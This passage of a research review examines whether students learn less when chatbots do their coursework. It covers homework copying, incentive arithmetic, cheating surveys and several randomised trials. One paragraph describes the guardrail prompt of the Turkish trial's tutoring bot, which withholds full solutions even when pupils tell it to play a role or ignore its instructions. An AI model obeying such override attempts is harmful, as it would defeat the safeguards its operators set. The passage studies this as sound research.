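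In 2008, only 14% of students got no benefit from answering homework questions correctly, but by 2017, 55% got none. In the last two years of the study, Glass and Kang also asked students how they did their homework. Students who benefited said they came up with their own answers, while students who said they copied answers from another source did not benefit.

Rutgers' *A Quick Google Search May Help Homework but Harms Grades* reports that some students scored high on homework but low on exams, with a gap of half a letter grade to a full one. Students who look up an answer usually find the right one, whereas working it out sometimes leads to a wrong answer, which lowers the homework mark but may help with learning. Homework marks were therefore misleading for these students, because those with the best marks had often learned the least. Glass warned that homework could become an ineffective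 ritual.

Students chose whether to copy rather than being assigned at random, so those who copied may have cared less about the course from the start. That could explain their low exam marks but not their high homework marks. The rise from 14% to 55% is harder to interpret, since Glass and Kang asked about copying only at the end. Rutgers blames smartphones, which spread during the same years, but other things spread then too. Still, the results fit well with the experiments on recall, and it would be surprising if copying an answer taught students as much as producing one.

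Still, web search could give students only what someone had already written. It worked well for factual questions and standard exercises, but less well for an essay question a lecturer had just invented.

### Learning from a chatbot or from web search

Researchers have recently begun to compare AI with search directly. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. People learned about a practical topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either an AI summary or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who used AI felt they had learned less deeply and wrote shorter, less original advice, which other people were less inclined to follow. This happened even when both groups had seen the same basic facts.

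Melumad and Yun attribute the difference to the work a search engine leaves to its user. Someone with a page of links has to open several, compare them and put together their own account, while someone with an AI summary gets a finished one. In Chi and Wylie's terms, the searcher is more likely to be constructive and the reader of the summary passive. But Melumad and Yun measured the quality of the advice people wrote, and someone may write short advice because they learned little or because they didn't feel like writing.

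In *Learning by Chatting*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) randomly assigned 80 adults to learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google, for at least ten minutes a day over eight days. The Google group switched off the AI summaries that appear above the search results. All participants took a knowledge test and kept a diary of how they had looked for information.

At the end, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.6 out of 17 on the test and the Google group 12.9, a difference of about 0.55 SD. But only 35 people completed the study, 14 with ChatGPT and 21 with Google. If the two tools were equally good, a gap this large in Google's favour would still turn up about 7% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A much larger study would be needed to settle the question. So many people dropped out that the two groups may no longer have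 been comparable, although those who stayed had similar scores on a short test at the start.

Two questions stood out, both of which required people to apply or evaluate what they had learned. The share of people who could interpret a particular nutrition label fell from 64% before the study to 57% afterwards in the ChatGPT group, and rose from 62% to 95% in the Google group. On a question comparing animal and plant protein, 21% of the ChatGPT group answered correctly, compared with 57% of the Google group. Mittal and colleagues picked these two out of nine multiple-choice questions after the fact, so the differences are only suggestive.

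The diaries suggest a possible explanation for the difference. People using Google typically began with a broad question and looked through several sites. They described checking something against another source in 19% of their diary entries, compared with 3% of ChatGPT entries, and mentioned judging a source's credibility in 31%, compared with none for ChatGPT. People using ChatGPT more often began with a question about themselves, and more often came away with a finished product. One asked how much of each nutrient a balanced meal should contain, and ChatGPT gave them a meal plan and offered a shopping list. That would help someone who only wanted a meal, but the participant was trying to learn the principle. Several people also complained that ChatGPT didn't show them real nutrition labels, a fault that a better product could fix.

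In both studies, people learned more by using search, despite two decades of worry that it made them forget. Search compares well here because it still leaves the user some reading and judging to do.

### Is AI a calculator for words?

Defenders of AI in education often compare it to the calculator. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2023 that schools had adapted to calculators and changed what they tested, and would have to do the same for AI, though he called AI a more extreme version of the same thing. Critics of calculators predicted that a generation would be unable to add up, but the evidence mostly went against them. Teachers changed their lessons, and pupils ended up slightly better at solving problems. But calculators turned out well under particular conditions, which may not all hold for AI.

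A calculator does much less of a pupil's work than a chatbot does, because it only carries out an operation the pupil has already chosen. To find out how much money Dev collected, the pupil has to decide to multiply, enter the right numbers and notice that £6,325 can't be right. An ordinary calculator also doesn't show its working, so a teacher who asks for the working can still see some of the pupil's thinking. A chatbot needs only a photograph of the question, and it will supply the working too. Given the Reformation essay, it can select which historians to rely on, produce a thesis and the best objection to it, and write the whole essay, as well as doing routine work such as formatting the bibliography.

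Defenders can reply that students can choose how much work to hand over, and that more powerful calculators didn't do more harm. Of Ellington's 54 studies, 22 used graphing calculators, which can plot an equation as a curve, and these tended to show larger benefits for problem solving. Ellington thought the gains might be greatest where schools had teaching materials designed around the calculator. This is a good argument for well-planned lessons with AI, but it is less reassuring about students working alone with a chatbot, who can hand over everything and have a motive to do so.

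Most pupils also learned the basics before relying on a calculator, or alongside it. Full Fact's *Will banning calculators raise maths performance?* reports that the English government's 2012 review aimed to go further, reserving calculators for pupils near the end of primary school who were already secure in written and mental arithmetic. It is hard to say when a similar rule for AI would let students start using it. Most children can master the short list of procedures in arithmetic by the age of eleven, but nobody finishes learning to judge arguments. Judging them well depends partly on knowing the subject, so a student who changes subject becomes partly a beginner again. A first-year history student may have written a hundred essays at school without ever having to weigh one historian's evidence against another's.

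It may be more practical to put the basics first within each task. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026), 105 university students worked on understanding a text. For one group, a program controlled when each student could use AI, following a policy designed partly to let them struggle first. These students did better on a test afterwards, and judged their own performance more accurately, than students who could use AI whenever they wanted. This is one short laboratory study, but it fits the research on attempting problems before a lesson.

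A calculator is also reliable: the same keys always produce the same correct answer. Mittal and colleagues reject the calculator analogy partly because a chatbot's output varies and reflects choices that its makers have built in and its users can't see. Their participants noticed, for instance, that ChatGPT assumed everyone ate meat. This objection is getting weaker for questions with definite answers, now that AI can do research calculations in physics. It remains stronger for history essays, where two competent answers can disagree and the student is supposed to learn to choose between them.

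Even a perfectly reliable chatbot would not solve the learning problem. Copying an answer teaches a student no more when the answer is correct, as Glass and Kang found with homework. Reliability may even make things worse, since it removes one of the few practical reasons to check. The mathematics teachers who revived estimation taught pupils to catch errors using their own knowledge of numbers. Similarly, to spot a nonsensical paragraph in an AI essay on the Reformation, students need to know enough about the subject, and they mostly acquire that knowledge by doing the reading.

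Finally, schools went on testing arithmetic without calculators. Even before the ban, two of the three English mathematics papers for 11-year-olds excluded them, and one of the three papers in the examination at 16 still does. The SAT also had a section without calculators from 2016, but the digital version that American students have taken since 2024 allows them throughout. Testing without calculators lets examiners see what pupils can do alone, and it gives pupils a reason to learn. Expecting a test made a large difference in the third experiment by Grinschgl and colleagues, where students who had to offload but expected a test lost almost nothing. Students don't have that reason to learn in a course assessed entirely by unsupervised essays.

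Adding an exam would restore it, but perhaps not for everyone. Many students in Glass and Kang's courses copied their homework even though they had exams coming.

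## Why students delegate graded work

Copying homework can be a good way to get a high grade even when an exam is coming, depending on how the course adds up its marks.

### When delegation pays

A student who delegates an essay gets a better coursework mark and some free time now. Later they lose what they would have learned, and any exam marks it would have earned them. Suppose that delegation raises coursework marks by 18% and lowers exam marks by 20%, which are the changes in homework and closed-book exam scores that the trade news site PPC Land reports from a study of Chinese secondary pupils who used AI. Let *w* be the share of the final mark that comes from coursework, and suppose the student would otherwise score equally well on both parts. Delegation then raises the final mark if

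0.18*w* > 0.20(1 − *w*)

which is true when *w* is above about 53%.

For example, a student who would have scored 60 on both parts gets 70.8 for coursework and 48 in the exam. If coursework counts for 30% of the final mark, the total falls from 60 to 54.8. If it counts for half, the total is 59.4, and if it counts for 70%, the total is 64. In a course with no exam, the student keeps the whole gain of 10.8 points. These totals leave out the value of time, and the Chinese pupils also spent about a third less time on their homework. When coursework counts for half, many students would happily give up 0.6 of a mark to save that much time.

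The 53% threshold depends on the student's starting marks. A student who would have scored 75 on coursework and 60 in the exam gains from delegation once coursework counts for more than 47%. A student who would have scored 90 on both can gain at most 10 points on coursework, so their threshold is about 64%. The percentages are averages for schoolchildren who used AI in various ways, and a student who delegates everything may lose more.

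More importantly, the calculation leaves out the risk of punishment, any guilt, and the value of knowing the subject in next year's courses or in a job. It also assumes that students know how much delegating will lower their exam marks, and that they don't care what their classmates are doing.

### Busy schedules, unclear rules and dull tasks

Some students in the Office for Students research similarly felt pressure to use AI even when they doubted it would help them learn, because it saved time in a busy schedule or seemed the most reliable route to a good grade. One said that AI had greatly improved their learning, but that it was easy to have it summarise several articles they should have been reading, and "to sit back and let AI do the work for you". Students were also frustrated that their universities didn't seem able to tell AI-written work from human work, which leaves those who do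 their own work feeling undercut.

Challenge Success (2026), an American organisation that surveys high schools, lists overwhelming workloads, disengagement from the material and disconnection from teachers among the causes of cheating. All three existed long before chatbots. A student who sees no point in an essay expects to learn little from writing it, so saving even a small amount of time can be reason enough to have AI do it.

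Unclear rules make it easier for students to delegate graded work. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at Middlebury College in Vermont, 19% of students did not understand the rules on AI, and only a third knew how to cite it. According to Kappan, an education magazine, 49% of high school students in a 2024–25 survey had used AI to generate ideas for schoolwork and 40% to revise or improve it, and teachers disagree about whether these uses are cheating.

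Where the rules on AI are vague, students can decide that their own use is allowed. *It's OK Because* (2026) lists students' justifications for using AI in academic writing. Some say that AI contributed too little to matter, or that using it is no different from using Grammarly or the university's writing centre. Others say that they chose the material themselves before AI wrote it up. But vague rules don't explain every case. One participant accepted that pasting in AI text could be unethical where a course forbids it, but often kept quiet about using AI because teachers would find it hard to prove.

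### What students think their classmates are doing

Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, surveyed three groups between June and September 2026: 1,201 Dartmouth undergraduates, 332 students about to start there, and a sample of 1,003 students at four-year colleges across the United States. They asked students about their own use of AI and about their peers'. Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, gives these figures for the national sample:

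| Use of AI | Say they do it | Say their peers do it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain difficult concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarise assigned readings | 39% | 60% |
| Create outlines | 35% | 50% |
| Draft essays | 23% | 54% |
| Solve problem sets without taking time to understand the answer | 11% | 49% |
| Paste in AI text with little editing or reflection | 8% | 50% |

Students gave similar answers about themselves and their peers for the most innocent use of AI, but very different answers for the worst uses. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon think this is partly because students won't admit to cheating but will report it in others. Students may also overestimate how often their peers cheat, or report the worst thing they have seen anyone do.

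That last possibility could explain a lot. If 8% of students paste in AI text and each student knows the habits of eight classmates, about half of all students will know at least one who does it. But by the same reasoning, almost everyone should know someone who uses AI to explain concepts, and only 58% said their peers did. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon similarly note that answers about self and peers match well on other questions, though they can't rule the explanation out. The explanation also depends on how students understood the question. Dartmouth (2026) describes the 50% as the share of their peers that students think paste in AI text. If students understood the question that way, either they greatly overestimate how many of their peers do it or many students who do it don't admit it.

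Students act on these beliefs whether or not they are accurate. In the same survey, 70% said that AI had made take-home work unfair, and 39% felt pressure to use it because their peers do. When a lecturer grades on a curve, or an employer compares applicants by their marks, a student who does their own work falls behind classmates who delegate. If everyone delegates, the ranking may be much the same as if no one did, but everyone learns less, and no student can prevent that by abstaining alone.

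An experiment with American parents shows the same kind of arms race. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that researchers asked parents how much they would pay for a premium AI subscription for their teenager, depending on how many local teenagers used AI. Parents would pay over 60% more when 80% of other teenagers used it than when 20% did. Information about AI's possible harms barely changed what they would pay, but it did make them more supportive of restricting AI for all pupils. They seem to have wanted limits for everyone, but not to limit their own child's use before others did the same.

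Colleges could try to ease the pressure by telling students how few of their peers say they paste in AI text. This would help if students overestimate how many others cheat, but the reassurance would be false if the 8% figure is low mostly because students under-report.

### Finished work feels like knowledge

The harm to exam marks can discourage students from delegating work only if they expect it. Like the students who kept rereading a passage, a student who follows every line of a chatbot's solution to a physics problem may overestimate what they have learned and conclude that they could have written the solution themselves. Full marks for the solution then seem to confirm that the student knows the material.

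Educational software can add to the false confidence. ALEKS, a mathematics program used by more than four million students a year, estimates what each student has mastered from their answers. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) warn that when students paste in AI answers, ALEKS may therefore credit them with knowledge they don't have.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned students to study a topic with or without AI. A week later, all the students took a test without AI, then estimated how they would have scored in the other group. Those who had studied without AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.2 percentage points, but the actual gain was 5.1 points. Those who had studied with AI estimated the gain at 3.8 points, which was nearly right.

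Both groups underestimated their scores, guessing that they had answered about 37% of the questions correctly when the average was 51%, so they weren't simply overconfident. The students without AI misjudged how much it would have helped, though some may have imagined having it during the test. Over 80% of students at the college already used AI, but they had evidently not learned from everyday use how much it helped. Students may have learned this by studying with AI and then taking a test without it, but a student who delegates coursework may not face such a test until the final exam.

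Most students know that relying on AI can harm critical thinking. CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* describes a survey by the research organisation RAND. The share of students who said using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking rose from 54% to 67% during 2025, while the share using it for homework rose from 48% in May to 62% in December. Students seem less worried about AI's effect on their own learning. In the Middlebury survey, 70% believed AI improved their understanding of course material, though only 41% thought it improved their grades.

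*An accountability moment is what makes AI work for learning* (Dickinson and Marshall, 2026) argues that students are choosing rationally, not out of confusion about AI, in a system that has removed the incentives to learn. The paper is probably right about the incentives, but the Middlebury students mostly thought they were learning more, so they wouldn't have felt they were giving anything up.

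### Why reported cheating has barely moved

Surveys mostly don't show more cheating, even though students delegate so much. Denise Pope and Victor Lee told the Stanford Graduate School of Education that for years before ChatGPT, about 60% to 70% of high school students reported at least one cheating behaviour in the previous month. In 2023 the figure was about the same or slightly lower. *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 4,354 students at six American high schools a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, also found that AI had not changed the pattern.

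Rismanchian and colleagues found a very different pattern in data from ALEKS when they compared the time students spent on word problems and graph problems. Students can paste word problems into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but graph problems require them to read and manipulate a plot on the screen, which was much harder to hand over. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% among college students and 31% among high school students. It fell by 9% among middle school students and did not detectably change among ten-year-olds, who have less freedom to use AI.

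To check whether students had simply become faster at word problems, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at 12 million answers to a university placement test from the makers of ALEKS. Some students take the test under supervision and others take it at home. The time spent on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems in the unsupervised tests and not at all in the supervised ones, whereas a general gain in speed would have shown up in both.

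Both findings can be right because the high school surveys count students who cheated at least once in the past month, not how often they cheated. A student who copied one answer from a friend in 2019 counts the same as one who has a chatbot do all their homework today. Well over half of students already meet that definition, and those students could cheat much more often without changing the total. Students may also have switched from copying friends to copying chatbots, or may not regard their use of AI as cheating.

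Some students also don't tell the truth. Pope thinks anonymous surveys get surprisingly honest answers, though she says students may understate how often they cheat. But Rismanchian and colleagues cite a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied it. Students under-reported having AI draft or edit text even in Contractor and Reyes's trial, where AI was allowed and they had nothing to hide. They also under-reported having it explain concepts (46% said they had, against 57% in the chat logs), so some had probably forgotten.

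Surveys are still useful for learning what students consider acceptable and how answers to the same question change over many years. The ALEKS records show how much behaviour has changed across millions of answers, but not which students used AI or why. Using AI to check a method during practice may not break any rules. Rismanchian told FutureEd, an education think tank, that students using AI as a tutor would be expected to spend longer on each problem, so the drop in time looks more like delegation. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS, though it has no obvious reason to want to find that students were bypassing its product.

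### Would students do the work without grades?

In the break-even example, students gain marks by delegating because coursework counts toward the grade. If *w* is zero, a student who delegates gains only time and loses a fifth of their exam mark. This might suggest that grades cause the problem and that teachers should stop grading coursework.

Contractor and Reyes suggest two ways grading could encourage delegation, though they didn't test either. Where grade inflation gives nearly everyone high marks, extra effort barely affects a student's grade, so ambitious students have AI do their coursework to make time for activities outside class that help them stand out. Students who value a degree mainly as a signal to employers also have little reason to care whether they learn anything.

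Ungraded work also makes it safer to fail. The history student could pursue a risky thesis about the printing press, find that it doesn't hold up, and admit it without losing marks. Some students have reasons to write that don't depend on marks. One participant in *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) said, "Writing itself is how I clarify my argument", and another, who had worked as a writer, would have been ashamed to let AI do the writing.

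The usual objection to ungraded work is that students often don't do it. The pressures that lead students to delegate a graded essay would also lead them to skip an ungraded one, and they learn no more by skipping an essay than by having a chatbot write it. As Roediger and Karpicke noted, students study more when they expect a test. Giving credit just for handing something in doesn't solve this, because students can hand in a chatbot's work.

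The reply is strongest when only one teacher drops grades. If a student has three graded essays due in other courses that week, the ungraded one will probably come last, however interesting it is.

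## Experiments in which students practise with AI and are tested without it

A student deciding whether to delegate a problem set to AI needs to know how much doing so will lower their exam score. Researchers can measure this with a randomised trial in which some students practise with AI, others practise without it, and everyone then takes the same test without AI.

Scores on practice work done with AI measure the student and the AI together, so they don't show what the student can do alone. Comparing a student's marks on that work with their marks in a supervised exam doesn't isolate the effect of AI either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a large gap between the two but warns against blaming AI for it, since homework and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing. Some of the students Glass and Kang studied had much better homework marks than exam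 marks years before ChatGPT.

### Mathematics practice in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. In the autumn of 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session the teacher went over a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam with their books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards the pupils' grades, so they had a reason to try hard at both.

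The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. The control classes used their textbooks and notes. Other classes also had GPT Base, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was much like the ChatGPT of the time. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with guardrails that made it give hints and withhold answers. The school had already placed pupils in classes at random, except for honours classes, which the main analysis leaves out.

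| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base as well | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor as well | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The scores for the AI groups are the control group's average plus the chatbot's estimated effect, adjusted for pupils' earlier grades and for differences between teachers and graders. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. In the exam, the GPT Base pupils scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor pupils did about as well as the control group.

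The 17% loss sounds worse than it is because the exams were hard and the average score was low. The loss was 5.4 percentage points, or about 0.2 SD, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. A simpler comparison of averages, planned in advance, put it at 3.5 points. Even so, that is a noticeable loss from one practice period. GPT Tutor's true effect on exam scores probably lay between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 2, so pupils who used it learned about as much as pupils with a textbook, even though they more than doubled their practice scores.

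GPT Base helped weaker pupils more than stronger ones during practice, which narrowed the gap between them. In the exam the gap was as wide as in the control group.

### How the guardrails worked

The two chatbots differed only in the hidden instructions that GPT-4 received with each problem. Bastani and colleagues reproduce these instructions in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper. GPT Base was instructed to tutor the pupil and follow the pupil's requests carefully. If a pupil asked for the answer, it usually gave one.

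GPT Tutor had instructions to ask first what the pupil had done so far and where they were stuck. It was to start with as small a hint as possible and never give the full solution, even if the pupil told it to play a role or ignore its instructions. Teachers also supplied the correct solution to each problem and a list of likely mistakes. In one problem, pupils had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. If a pupil hadn't started, GPT Tutor was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the pupil said the slope was 2, which is just the number in front of *x*, it was to warn them that the equation wasn't yet in a form that shows the slope. (The slope is 2/3.)

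GPT Base also gave the correct answer only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It used a wrong method 42% of the time, and used the right method but made an arithmetic error 8% of the time.

The GPT Base pupils might have done badly either because they learned wrong methods or because they copied answers without learning any. Bastani and colleagues think it was mainly copying. When GPT Base tended to use a wrong method on a practice problem, pupils scored lower on that problem but did not do reliably worse on the matching exam problem. GPT Base's arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although high school pupils should find slips much easier to catch. In the first session, 38% of pupils' opening messages to GPT Base just repeated the question, 29% asked for the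 answer, and only 8% asked for help. By the fourth session, the most common opening message to GPT Tutor was the pupil's own attempt at an answer.

Copying is the more likely explanation, but the trial doesn't rule out some harm from errors. The same analysis implies a loss of 3.5 points on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base always got right, but that estimate is too imprecise to exclude zero. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solutions, so the trial can't show how much each difference helped.

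After each exam, the pupils rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. GPT Base pupils did not think they had learned less or done worse than the control group. GPT Tutor pupils thought they had done better, though they hadn't. A school that relied on these ratings would have wrongly concluded that GPT Base did no harm and that GPT Tutor improved exam results. The researchers also asked how many minutes of exam time pupils would give up to have AI help, and GPT Tutor pupils offered almost four minutes more than the control group.

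### A chatbot that is always right

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments lasting about 15 minutes each. They gave the chatbot the solutions so that it would not give wrong answers. In the first experiment, people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems and could get a correct answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The second experiment also used fractions, and the third used SAT practice reading questions.

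| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Second, fractions | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Third, reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm because Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed people in the control group who were bad at fractions, but similar people in the AI group could copy enough answers to stay in. In the second experiment, the researchers used a short test beforehand to decide who stayed in, and they also gave the control group a sidebar that later disappeared. The loss shrank from 0.45 SD to 0.20 SD, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The Turkish pupils who used GPT Base had almost exactly the same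 loss, but Liu's chatbot gave correct answers, so copying can evidently do harm even when the answers are right.

In all three experiments, the AI group solved fewer problems. About half of the gap came from skipping more problems, and the rest came from giving more wrong answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary effort feels slow after a run of instant answers, and that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do. But the researchers paid all participants the same regardless of their answers, and told them there was no penalty for mistakes. Students in a graded exam have a much better reason to keep going, so they would probably skip fewer problems.

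People in the second experiment also reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The 37 people who had access to the AI but said they didn't use it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although both groups had worked alone. People who choose to ignore an AI are probably more capable or more determined than average, even though the groups had similar scores on the short test at the start. The same may be true of people who ask only for hints, so their results don't show that hints are harmless.

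### Programmers learning a new library

Professionals also learn less when AI does the work for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers two tasks using Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program do several things at once. None had used it before. Half had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks. The developers had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. They then took a quiz without AI, which covered the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

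The AI group scored 4.15 points (0.74 SD) lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin describe as 17% or two grade points. The AI group was not reliably faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which fits research on learning from failed attempts.

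Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how developers used the assistant. Four had it write all the code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had the assistant write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code, and scored 86%. Four others repeatedly asked the assistant to find and fix their errors. They took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Because the groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, the scores can't show which approach is best.

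Shen did this research during a fellowship at Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The company sells AI coding tools, so it had little reason to want this result.

Shen and Tamkin's early trial runs showed how hard it is to keep a control group from using AI. In the first, 35% of the control group used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin eventually moved to another recruitment platform where they could record people's screens. Secret AI use in the control group makes the two groups more alike, so a trial that doesn't check for it will usually underestimate the harm.

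### A test 45 days later

The Turkish pupils, the online participants and the developers all took their tests soon after practising, so their results don't show whether students who relied on AI would later catch up or fall further behind. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) tested students after a longer delay. He randomly assigned 120 business students at a Brazilian university to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence, either with ChatGPT running GPT-4 or with textbooks, articles and ordinary web search, and gave them two weeks. After 45 days, 85 of them took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions, many of which required applying a concept to a new situation.

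The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD. The ChatGPT group had also spent much less time preparing, an average of 3.2 hours against 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 6.5, so the shorter preparation may explain about 40% of it. That part is still a real loss, because students could have used the time they saved to study more and evidently mostly didn't.

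Barcaui interprets the result as faster forgetting, but he didn't test the students when they finished preparing. His forgetting curves assume that both groups started out knowing everything. The ChatGPT group may have learned less and then forgotten at the same rate as the control group. The test also covered all the topics, while each student had prepared only one, so it partly measured what students had picked up elsewhere. Nobody checked whether the control group had avoided AI. Thirty-five students never took the test, though similar numbers dropped out of each group.

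Some trials with the same basic design have found gains. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, for example, students who used AI as a tutor were still ahead a week later, while the gains faded for students who had AI write for them.

### A Hungarian trial that students overturned

A longer trial in a real, graded course would resolve many of these doubts. Benedek and Sziklai (2025), in *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes*, tried to run one at Corvinus University of Budapest, in an operations research course that normally has 100 to 120 students. Operations research uses mathematics to plan activities such as deliveries and production. The year before, one student had given a chatbot the entire program that generated the exam sheets and copied the output without reading it, so the exam he handed in contained solutions to other students' questions as well as his own.

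In spring 2025, Benedek and Sziklai randomly assigned half the students to a group that could use AI in class and in exams. The other half wrote their tests on offline computers, with their notes. Students could withhold their data from the study but couldn't choose their group, because hardly anyone would have chosen to go without AI. At the end, both groups were to take a short paper test without AI.

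To keep the grades fair, students in the group with the lower average on a test received extra points to close the gap. The adjustment was large on the second midterm, where the AI group averaged 11.5 points out of 18 and the offline group 5.9. The university's ethics board and the student council had approved the plan.

Many students still thought the trial was unfair. Extra points could equalise the grades, but students with AI could still spend the time they saved on other courses, and stipends and free tuition depended on average grades. Some students with AI allegedly mocked the offline students in online forums. About a dozen students went to the press, and one appealed to Hungary's State Secretary for Higher Education, who wrote that the trial might harm students' equal chances. One week before the exam period, the university merged the groups, let everyone use AI in the final exam,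 and allowed them to discard their midterm results.

This ruined the main comparison. The paper test had 50 true-or-false statements, so a student who guessed every time would average 25. If a student knows *k* answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is

*k* + (50 − *k*)/2

The AI group averaged 30.1, equivalent to knowing about ten answers, and the offline group averaged 27.7, equivalent to about five. The offline students had just learned that they could rely on AI in the final and had much less reason to study, so the AI group's lead is not evidence that AI helped.

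Benedek and Sziklai conclude that uncontrolled AI use reduced knowledge by 20 to 40 percentage points compared with earlier years. The scores were very low, but this estimate is weak because earlier students took different exams and the paper test was worth only 10 of the course's 100 points. Students could get a top grade without earning any points on it, so many may not have prepared.

The episode shows why there are so few long trials with real grades. Students resent being kept from a tool that their classmates can use. But if nothing is at stake, they may not behave as they would in a real course. Benedek and Sziklai suspect that weak incentives explain much of the disagreement among studies of AI and learning. The Turkish trial could use real grades, perhaps because it took up only a small part of the course and gave everyone in a class the same tools. Researchers could also swap the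 groups halfway through the term, though students would still complain if the harder topics fell in their half without AI.

### What the trials have in common

| Trial | People tested | AI tool | Time until test | Test | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Nearly 1,000 pupils, in three groups | GPT-4 | Same session | School mathematics | −0.2 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Same trial | GPT-4 with guardrails | Same session | School mathematics | None detected |
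| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults | GPT-5 with solutions | None | Fractions | −0.20 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | 168 adults | GPT-5 with solutions | None | Reading | −0.42 SD |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | GPT-4o | None | Programming quiz | −0.74 SD |
| Barcaui | 85 undergraduates | GPT-4 | 45 days | Multiple choice on AI | −0.68 SD |
| Benedek and Sziklai | 95 undergraduates | Students' choice | End of term | True or false | Unclear |

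The effects are smallest in the largest trials, probably because a small trial can produce a statistically significant result only if the measured difference is large. With 52 people, for example, the difference has to exceed about 0.56 SD. An estimate of 0.2 SD is therefore safer than 0.7 for the effect of a single practice session with an unrestricted chatbot.

Except in the Hungarian trial, students used AI only briefly. The Turkish pupils had four sessions, the Brazilian students two weeks, and those in the other experiments less than an hour. Small losses could build up over a degree, or students could learn to use AI more sensibly after doing badly in an exam.

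Most of the trials also used older models. GPT-4 got half of the Turkish school's problems wrong, while current models can do research calculations in physics. A better model might explain things better, but it would also be easier to copy from. Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish trial, told Tech & Learning that AI is already good at providing answers and that more advanced AI won't remove the problem. The experiments with GPT-5 support his view, since a chatbot that had the solutions still did harm. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable difference between model versions, but this is only mildly reassuring because the versions it discusses are ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to do more damage than chatbots because users no longer have to think about what to ask.

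Finally, the tests mostly covered mathematics, programming or recall, where answers are easy to mark. The SAT reading questions and the quiz questions on finding errors in code come closest to testing critical thinking. No one in these trials took the Watson-Glaser or had to weigh conflicting sources, so the trials provide indirect evidence about the history student who delegates the Reformation essay.

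## Learning losses over months and years in ordinary schooling

What happened in Hungary shows why researchers rarely randomise AI use for months at a time. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in education, of which only 20 gave credible evidence of cause and effect. To study AI's effects over years, researchers mostly have to follow students who decide for themselves whether to use it, and find a fair comparison. Two large studies from 2026 did this, one with Chinese secondary pupils and one with users of the mathematics program ALEKS.

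### Comparing changes

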